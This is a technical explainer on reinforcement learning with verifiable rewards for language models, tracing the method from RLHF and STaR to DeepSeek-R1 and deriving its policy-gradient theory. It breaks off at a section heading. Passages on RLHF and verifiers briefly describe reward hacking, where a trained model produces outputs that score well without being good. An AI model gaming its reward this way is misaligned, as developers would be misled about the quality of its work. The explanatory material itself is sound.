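# Reinforcement learning of language models on questions with checkable answers

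## What the training step is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) further trains a language model that can already predict text. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, such as a competition math problem, and writes a solution. A program compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs tests if the answer is code. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful solutions and, in most versions, less likely to repeat those in failed ones. Developers have used the method at large scale since 2024, and it produced "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought (the working before the final answer) when given a hard question.

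### Predicting text and imitating answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Its context is the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. For any context, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 0.92 and divide the rest among tens of thousands of other tokens. To produce text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It stops when it draws the token that marks the end of the text.

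Pretraining is where most of these probabilities come from. The model goes through an enormous pile of existing text, and at each position training adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, it adds about 0.7 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a typical case from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model went through 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English.

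Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given the line "Write a story about a wise frog", it may well continue with four more writing exercises, because such a line tends to continue that way on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks.

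Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different text. Someone writes a story about a wise frog, the developer pairs it with the instruction, and the model trains to predict the story token by token. A few thousand such pairs can turn a base model into one that answers instructions. But someone has to supply every answer, and the model only practices continuing text that someone else wrote.

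### Scoring text the model wrote itself

That second problem is older than today's language models. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues called it exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). During training, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it. In use, it predicts from its own earlier words, some of them wrong, and one mistake can lead it into contexts that training never covered. An existing partial remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training but keep the stored sentence as the target. This can teach the model to make errors. Suppose the stored sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the target is "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" again.

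Their alternative was reinforcement learning. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability in a given context. An *action* is the choice of one token. A *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the policy, from the prompt to the end-of-text token, and the *reward* is a number that scores it. SFT uses training data that give the right token at every position. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answer the model writes, then raises or lowers the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. A correct proof by an unusual route earns full reward, whereas SFT on the textbook proof would lower the probability of that route.

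But the policy has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible ten-word sentences, and Ranzato and colleagues never got training from a random policy to converge in reasonable time. They therefore started with ordinary next-word training, which narrowed the model's uncertainty from about 10,000 candidate words to about 50. Then they applied reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each sentence and extended it backward in steps until it covered the whole sentence.

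They rewarded the model with automatic scores that researchers already used to evaluate such systems, BLEU and ROUGE, which both count overlapping runs of words between the output and a reference text. On German-to-English translation, the BLEU score rose from 17.7 with pure imitation to 20.7. In summarization, training on ROUGE improved the ROUGE score, but the model scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the model trained only by imitation.

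### Learned preferences and fixed checks

Word overlap is a poor judge of an open-ended answer, since two good stories about a frog may share hardly a phrase. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced it with a model of what people like. The resulting system, InstructGPT, became the template for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote model answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its base model GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
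2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A separate *reward model* trained on these rankings to give each output a score, such that the gap between two scores is the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. A gap of 1 means roughly a 73% chance.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, without any human labels, the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifted the policy toward higher scores.

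Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time.

Still, a reward model only estimates human preferences, which differ from person to person. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A policy trained heavily against a reward model can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model produced in step 1.

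A verifiable reward does not require that guess. Lambert compares two prompts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. The first is a request to explain opportunity cost, and scoring the reply means judging its clarity, completeness and helpfulness. The second is a request for the sum of all primes below 20. A short script can score that reply by extracting the final number and returning 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. To check a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the script runs the code on a few inputs with known outputs. The checking program is called the *verifier*, and the stored answer, 77 in the primes example, is called the *reference answer*.

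Such a check stays the same however far training moves the policy, and it needs no training itself. DeepSeek gave both reasons for not using learned reward models in its math and coding rewards. It had found that they were prone to reward hacking in long runs and that retraining them took a lot of computation. The check covers only the final answer, 77, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound calculation.

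RLVR also covers only some of what people want from a language model. About 57% of the customer prompts that OpenAI collected to train InstructGPT were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification or question answering, which are the easiest to mark automatically. This is probably the main reason RLVR is used alongside preference training instead of replacing it. Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF.

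### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Rewarding a model for right answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and several groups tried it on language models well before the method had a name. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a simple loop that hardly looks like reinforcement learning. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset. They discarded the attempts with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, and repeated the process using the improved model to write the new attempts.

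On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model got 72.5% right. The same base model, GPT-J, got 60.0% when trained to give the answer directly, and GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, got 73.0% with the same kind of training. On grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.7%, which is still very low.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filter approximates a standard reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The zero wipes out whatever a failed attempt would have contributed. It follows that a question the model never solves teaches it nothing, and in their runs the loop did eventually stop solving new ones. Their workaround was to put the correct answer into the prompt, ask for reasoning that leads to it, and then train on that reasoning as if the hint had never been there. (Later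 RLVR algorithms usually compare each attempt with an average, so that failures push probabilities down. They too get nothing from a question on which every attempt fails.)

Two of STaR's problems recur in later work. The first is that a model must already answer some questions correctly before the training can improve it. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. The second is that the filter keeps faulty reasoning if the final answer is correct, and on a question with five options a blind guess is correct a fifth of the time. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more correct attempts, more of those attempts had faulty reasoning, and the models trained on them performed worse.

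The method became famous through OpenAI's o1, whose training is still largely undisclosed. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 12, 2024) introduced o1 as a model that had learned, through large-scale reinforcement learning, to work through problems in a chain of thought. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. The announcement described neither the training questions nor the reward, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, remarked at the time that OpenAI had published little about how the training worked. The widely shared view that o1 was trained with RLVR is therefore an inference.

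The name came two months later. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released an openly documented set of models and called the last stage of their recipe "Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards", because the model earns a reward only if a check confirms its answer. According to Lambert, the plan had been to call it RL with Ground Truth rewards. That name fits arithmetic, where an answer can be compared with a single stored one. It fits less well for code, where many different programs pass the same tests, or for an instruction like "answer in exactly three paragraphs". "Verifiable" covers all three, since a program can check the result.

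In January 2025 DeepSeek published a training method and the model weights. Its researchers suspected that human-written solutions limit a model, partly because people tend to leave out the checking and second thoughts that help them reach an answer. So for the variant R1-Zero they skipped SFT and ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for the required format. R1-Zero became far better at competition math, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers used some SFT in training the main model, R1.

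Even without SFT, the model had already seen examples of reasoning in pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages in it included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes this exposure lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then sort.

### Where the step sits in a 2026 pipeline

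Lambert (2026), in the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, divides the training of a current model into three stages. The first is pretraining on web text. The second is mid-training, which uses the best of the web text together with written-out reasoning and blends into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on complete chains of thought. The third is reinforcement learning, which on balance now takes more computation than pretraining.

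The middle stage makes the term "base model" less clear. Lambert doubts that a base model with almost no chain-of-thought ability still exists, in public or inside the companies. If reflective reasoning appears during reinforcement learning on a recent base model, the text used to train that model may well have already contained such reasoning.

The recipes that follow this outline have changed quickly. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the sequence from InstructGPT to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model that the Chinese company Xiaomi built around several specialist models.

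| Model | Stages after pretraining, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT; reward model from human rankings; PPO against the reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT; direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model; RLVR |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT on thousands of readable chains of thought; reinforcement learning mainly on checked answers; SFT on selected outputs and general data; reinforcement learning on checked answers and learned preferences |
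| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | SFT; separate training of about six specialist models; distillation of the specialists into one model |

In the newest change, shown in the last row, developers make several copies of the fine-tuned model and train each to specialize in one domain, using reinforcement learning among other methods. They then merge the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A single student model generates its own rollouts, and at each token training moves its probabilities toward those of the specialist for that kind of question. The student trains on its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets a target for every token, as in SFT. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use the technique. Developers who use it may have applied the right-or-wrong marks only when training the specialists, not the student.

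## Theory: text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning textbooks usually describe a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state the learner picks an action, which leads to a new state and may earn a reward. "Markov" means that the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Text generation fits this description exactly if each token counts as an action. It also fits a much simpler description in which the whole answer is one action. Researchers disagree about which description suits language models better.

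### One token, one decision

Take a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set up the process in what is now the usual way:

- The state $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ is the prompt plus every token written so far, in other words the context.
- The action $a_t = y_t$ is one token of the vocabulary. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token.
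- The transition appends the token to the context.
- The episode ends when the model picks the end-of-text token. In practice it also ends at a length limit.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the verifier's mark $R(x, y)$ arrives: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The goal of training is to maximize the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)]$. When each reward is 0 or 1, this is the model's average success rate on the training questions.

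Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" and the model splits 17 into 10 and 7. It writes "60 + 42 = 102" and stops. If each number and symbol is a single token, the rollout consists of six decisions, including the decision to stop. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Step | State before the choice | Chance of a right answer from here | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is 17 × 6? | 0.25 | 60 | 0 |
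| 2 | What is 17 × 6? 60 | 0.50 | + | 0 |
| 3 | What is 17 × 6? 60 + | 0.50 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | What is 17 × 6? 60 + 42 | 0.90 | = | 0 |
| 5 | What is 17 × 6? 60 + 42 = | 0.90 | 102 | 0 |
| 6 | What is 17 × 6? 60 + 42 = 102 | 1.00 | end of text | 1 |

The middle column is the *value* of each state, written $V(s)$: the expected reward if the policy carries on from there. The advantage of a token is the amount by which it raises that value. Writing "42" takes the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.90, so its advantage is 0.40, while the plus sign has an advantage of zero. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, use the fact that these differences telescope:

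$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = R(x, y) - V(x).$$

Here the value after the last token is the reward itself. In the example, the advantages of 0.25, 0, 0.40, 0, 0.10 and 0 add up to 0.75, which is the reward of 1 minus the 0.25 expected at the start. So the verifier's mark determines the total credit for a rollout, but not how to divide it among the tokens.

### What is odd about this process

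When a language model picks "42", the next state is always the old context with "42" at the end. All the randomness is in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. In chess or robotics, the next state is less predictable because the opponent can reply in different ways or the robot's wheels may slip. Researchers can also return a language model to any earlier state, which they can't do with a robot that has fallen over. To estimate how promising "60 + 42" is, they can add it after the prompt and sample a hundred continuations.

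The states also form a tree whose branches never rejoin. In chess, different orders of moves often reach the same position, so what a program learns about that position is useful for all of them. A text that begins "60 + 42" never reaches the same state as one that begins "42 + 60", because the state contains the whole history. This makes the Markov property hold trivially, but it also means that a long rollout soon reaches states that no earlier rollout visited. Learning carries over from one rollout to another only because the network responds similarly to similar contexts.

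A language model also has far more actions available than a Go player. The player chooses among at most 361 points, while a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 options at every step. That gives 10<sup>5000</sup> possible answers of 1,000 tokens. A learner with no prior knowledge that sees only a score for the complete answer may have to try all of them to find the best. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) proves this for a simplified case and shows that a learner can need far fewer attempts if it gets a score for each token. In practice the search is far smaller, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, as Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues note in *Back to Basics* (2024).

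Games also come with a reward, since their rules define a win, but ordinary text has no such rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) therefore treats text generation as a decision process with no given reward, so developers have to derive one from data. On questions with a reference answer, the verifier provides the reward, but only at the end of the rollout.

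### The whole answer as one action

If the environment does nothing between giving the prompt and marking the answer, the intermediate states may be unnecessary. Ahmadian and colleagues argue for dropping them. They treat the prompt as the only state and the complete answer as the only action, so the episode ends after one step. This is called a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine. The player looks at the situation, chooses one arm to pull and receives a payout. Here, each possible answer is an arm.

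The two framings sound very different, but under the usual assumptions they lead to the same update. A training step moves the parameters along the *policy gradient* $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. For a single question in the one-action framing, $J$ is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is again an average over answers that the policy writes:

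$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each in its own context, so the logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

Substituting it gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

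The token-level framing leads to the same expression. Its standard gradient multiplies each token's term by the reward that comes after that token. When the only reward comes at the end, that reward is $R$ for every token.

This relies on not discounting rewards. In many reinforcement learning problems, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, so early actions get less credit for late rewards. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared $\gamma = 1$ with $\gamma = 0.95$ in a task that rewarded the sentiment of generated film-review text. The sentiment scores were about the same, but the text was noticeably more natural with discounting. This supports the token-level framing, but $\gamma = 0.95$ does not transfer to long reasoning, because the first token of a 1,000-token chain of thought would get about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>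 of the reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that virtually all implementations for preference training use $\gamma = 1$. He argues that the score is for the answer as a whole, and that there is no principled reason to give its opening words less weight.

Giving zero reward to the tokens in the middle of an answer does not change the average gradient, even if they deserve some of the reward. A reader can often tell well before the end that a solution is going to work, which suggests that they do. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves the result by assuming that every token has an unknown true reward and that the mark for the whole answer equals the (possibly discounted) sum of these rewards. The whole-answer mark is then enough to estimate the token-level gradient without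 bias. Part of the reason is that rewards earned before a given token cannot depend on the choice of that token, so their contribution averages out.

"Without bias" refers to the average over many rollouts, and the estimate from a single rollout can be far off. In the example, the plus sign gets as much credit as "42". Over thousands of rollouts such errors average out, because plus signs also appear in wrong answers, but a training run has a limited number of rollouts per question. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists as an open area of research the problem of working out which tokens in a long answer led to its one reward.

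### Where the two framings part

The equivalence holds for the exact gradient under the current policy. Algorithms depart from that gradient in at least two places, where the choice of a token or an answer as the unit matters.

One is learned value estimates. PPO trains a second model to predict the middle column of the table, and can then give "42" a large advantage and the plus sign none. Methods in the one-action style give every token in the rollout the same advantage, here 0.75 if they only subtract the average reward. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards on that question, which would make it about 1.73. With perfect estimates, PPO's advantages would be less noisy and just as correct on average. But if the second model wrongly puts the value of "60 + 42" at 0.30, writing "42" appears to lower the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.30, and training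 may make a correct step in a correct answer less likely.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, noticed that standard preference training mixes the two framings. The reward model treats the reply as a single action, while PPO estimates values and makes updates token by token. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether the token-by-token part was useful. On chat replies and summaries of Reddit posts, simple whole-answer training beat PPO's win rate by 3.2% to 20.3% across all their datasets and base models. The reward also fell steadily as PPO was set to rely more heavily on its value estimates.

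Those tasks used a learned reward model, so they are indirect evidence about long chains of thought marked right or wrong. Evidence from Alibaba's Qwen team is closer to RLVR. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) leave out value models because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones in a general way. By contrast, He and colleagues conjecture that PPO should do better in theory because its values differ from state to state. The disagreement is about how well a network can learn to predict success from a partial answer, which the mathematics of the decision process cannot settle.

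The other departure is the limit on each update. Writing rollouts is slow, so developers often make several updates with one batch. After the first update the policy has changed, and the remaining updates use answers from a slightly outdated version of it. The standard correction reweights each answer by how much more likely the current policy is to write it:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

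For a whole answer, this ratio is a product with one factor per token. If the current policy raises the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by a factor of 1.01, the product is 1.01<sup>1000</sup>, or about 21,000, and that one answer outweighs the rest of the batch. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token, here 1.01, and stop pushing a token's probability further once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the intended direction.

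The token ratios are much better behaved, but they no longer give the gradient of the success rate. Han and Hu show that they give the gradient of a substitute objective, which corrects the choice of each token but still takes the contexts from the old policy. Zheng and colleagues work out when the substitute is good enough. They write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$ and keep only the first-order terms of the product:

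$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t.$$

With 1,000 tokens and $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is close, at 1.100. At $\delta_t = 0.01$, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. So the longer the answers, the closer the two policies have to be for a token-by-token update to have nearly the same effect as a whole-answer update.

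The gap comes partly from outdated rollouts and partly from software. Developers typically generate rollouts with one program and train on them with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. In experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues found training most stable when each batch was used for one update and the importance weights corrected for the difference in software. When they used each batch for several updates, they also needed to limit the probability ratios.

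### Tool results, user turns and agents

So far the model has written everything after the prompt, but this changes when it can use a Python interpreter. For example, the model writes code that prints 17 * 6, the interpreter returns "102", and the model writes "The answer is 102." The returned "102" is in the context, so it is part of the state and affects every later token, but the model did not choose it. The same is true of a message that a user sends halfway through a conversation.

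The probability of the whole exchange now includes factors for what the interpreter or user does. These factors do not depend on the model's parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains for transitions in general. This leaves the same sum as before, over the tokens that the model wrote. In code, this means masking out the returned tokens. If a programmer forgets the mask, a successful rollout trains the model to write the interpreter's output itself, even though it is supposed to call the interpreter.

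Running code also removes other conveniences of the token-level process. Transitions are no longer known in advance, since the model often runs code to get a result it cannot predict. The text may not be the full state either. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use an interpreter that keeps its variables between calls, and they define the state as the question, the interaction history and the interpreter's current condition. To go back to an earlier point, researchers would have to restore the interpreter as well as the text.

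Cheng and colleagues also describe a subtler effect of tool output. They say that because the policy would not necessarily have written this text itself, it is more likely to continue with tokens to which it gives extremely low probability. This makes training less stable. Their runs collapsed with four updates per batch and recovered with one.

For agents that take dozens of steps, some developers prefer a coarser unit than the token. Agent-R1's *Step-level MDP*, a documentation page for an agent-training framework, defines the state as the prompt the model receives at each step and the action as its complete response. The environment then produces the next prompt. It can keep the full history, as the token-level process does, or summarize, cut or replace earlier text, which is useful when the full history no longer fits into the context.

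Each step is in effect a one-action problem like the one Ahmadian and colleagues describe, except that the action now influences the model's next input. Within a step, the log-probability of the response is still a sum over its tokens, so the same algorithms apply. Discounting also makes sense again, as Lambert notes, because a search query and the purchase that follows it are separate decisions. Two different histories can lead to the same state if the environment summarizes them in the same words. According to the Agent-R1 page, the process is still a valid MDP if the transition is well defined. Strictly, an MDP requires the next prompt to depend only on the current prompt and response. If the agent has edited files that the summary does not mention, the prompt shows only part of the state.

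*When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses both levels to train models on a repeated slot-machine game, in which on each turn the model writes some text and chooses a machine. The upper process runs from turn to turn and collects the payouts. The lower process runs from token to token within each turn and receives that turn's payout at the last token.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many versions of the objective include a KL penalty, as InstructGPT's did, relative to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a weight $\beta$ on the penalty, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, write the objective for a single question as

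$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm in the penalty is also a sum over tokens. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, that token adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the penalty before multiplication by the weight $\beta$. Programs can therefore apply the penalty token by token or once per answer.

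This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives it line by line. First, take $\beta$ out of the expectation and combine the reward with the logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to 1. Dividing by its total fixes that:

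$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference model with the probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

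With a right-or-wrong mark, the formula gets very simple. Every right answer gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong one the factor 1. If the reference model succeeds with probability $p$, the best policy succeeds with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

If $p = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Right answers then have a weight of 1.85 and wrong ones 0.75, so the success rate becomes about 0.71. If $p = 0$, the success rate stays at zero for any $\beta$, because the factor is multiplied by zero.

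The best policy keeps the reference model's proportions among right answers. Suppose the reference model splits 17 into 10 and 7 in 20% of its attempts and uses column multiplication in 5%, and these are its only successful methods. The best policy then uses them in 57% and 14% of its attempts, which is still a ratio of four to one.

The best policy also divides credit among the tokens, although the reward does not. Its probability for a token is the reference probability times $Z(s_{t+1})/Z(s_t)$, where $Z(s)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's continuations from state $s$. If the table gives the reference model's probabilities, the probabilities of "60" and "42" each rise by a factor of 1.61 and that of "102" by 1.09, each in its own context. The probabilities of the plus sign, the equals sign and the end-of-text token don't change. The product of these factors is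 2.84, which is the factor by which the probability of the whole answer rises.

Rafailov and colleagues develop this into a general result. In the token-level process with a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta},$$

where $Q^*(s, a)$ is the best achievable future reward, net of penalties, after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ is the corresponding quantity before the choice. A language model computes its probabilities in the same form, by exponentiating a score for each token and rescaling. It follows that *any* language model is the best policy for some token-level reward. This sounds more impressive than it is, since the reward in question may be a very strange one. The useful part is that the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference model can serve as a measure of how much each token contributed.

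They illustrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on preferences between whole answers. In a summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words and stayed about the same for most other tokens. The demonstration is attractive, but it is qualitative and limited to summaries of a few dozen words.

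### From the best policy to an actual run

The KL penalty in the formula ties the trained model closely to its reference model when $\beta = 0.5$. But Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common with the move to RLVR, and that many reasoning recipes turn it off. *RePO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also notes that implementations of GRPO often set $\beta$ to 0.

At a small $\beta$ such as 0.01, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 10<sup>43</sup>, so even if the reference model answers correctly only once in a million attempts, the best policy answers correctly practically every time. If the reference model's probability of a correct answer were exactly zero, the best policy's would be too, but a language model gives every token some probability, so exact zeros hardly occur unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the best policy approaches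 the reference model restricted to its right answers. When $\beta$ is exactly 0, all policies that always answer correctly maximize the objective equally, including one that has memorized a bare "102". Which of them a run approaches depends on the starting point and the path of training.

Some methods also update the reference model during training. Song and colleagues measure the penalty from the policy that generated the latest rollouts, so it limits how far the policy moves in each round rather than in total. If each run with $\beta = 0.5$ reached the best policy and that policy became the next reference model, the success rate in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.71, then to 0.95 and 0.99. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, even with a fixed reference model, repeated updates with an idealized form of GRPO bring the success rate to a stable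 level above the reference model's.

In practice, sampling is the tighter limit. Song and colleagues draw 16 rollouts per question in each round. If each rollout has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, 1,000 rounds on the same question have only a 1.6% chance of producing a right answer, assuming nothing else changes the odds. Until one appears, the question itself provides no training signal toward the right answer, whatever the formula gives.

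The derivation of the best policy treats each question separately, as if the policy could set its probabilities for 17 × 6 without changing those for 17 × 8. A network uses the same parameters for both, so training on a question it sometimes gets right usually raises or lowers its chances on one it has never solved. The formula for the best policy leaves this out, so it cannot be used to settle whether RLVR gives a model new abilities.

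## Theory: how one right-or-wrong mark changes every token's probability

A verifier gives one number for a whole rollout, but training has to change the probability of each token. The oldest rule for turning that number into token-level updates is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. PPO and GRPO build on it. Most disagreements about the newer rules concern what to divide the update by and how far to trust rollouts from a slightly different version of the model.

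### REINFORCE

The policy gradient is an average over every answer the model could write. Nobody can compute that average for a real model, so REINFORCE estimates it from sampled answers. Suppose the model answers "What is 17 × 6?" with a single token, and assigns probabilities of 0.25 to 102, 0.50 to 92 and 0.25 to 112. The correct answer, 102, earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the expected reward $J$ is 0.25.

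The previous section used the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ to write the gradient of $J$ as the average of $R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a)$ over the tokens $a$ that the model samples. REINFORCE samples one token, looks up its reward and uses this product in place of the average. To see what this does to the probabilities, one more derivative is needed. The network computes a score $z_v$ for each token, called a *logit*, and converts the logits to probabilities with $\pi(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating the logarithm gives

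$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi(a) & \text{if } v = a, \\ -\pi(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model samples 102, the estimates for the three logits are therefore +0.75, −0.50 and −0.25. If it samples a wrong answer, the reward is 0, so all three estimates are 0. The model samples 102 a quarter of the time, so the estimates average 0.1875, −0.125 and −0.0625, which are exactly the derivatives of the success rate. For example, the derivative with respect to the logit of 102 is 0.25 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875.

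In a longer answer, the same rule applies to every token in its own context, with the same reward, but the size of the push on the token's logit depends on $1 - \pi(a)$. A token sampled with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one sampled with probability 0.25 gets 0.75. So a rollout changes the model's choices mostly where the model was uncertain.

The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the update rule, though Lambert suspects that Williams chose the word first. The rule multiplies a learning rate, an "offset reinforcement" and the gradient of the log-probability. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus some number $b$, called the *baseline*.

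### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

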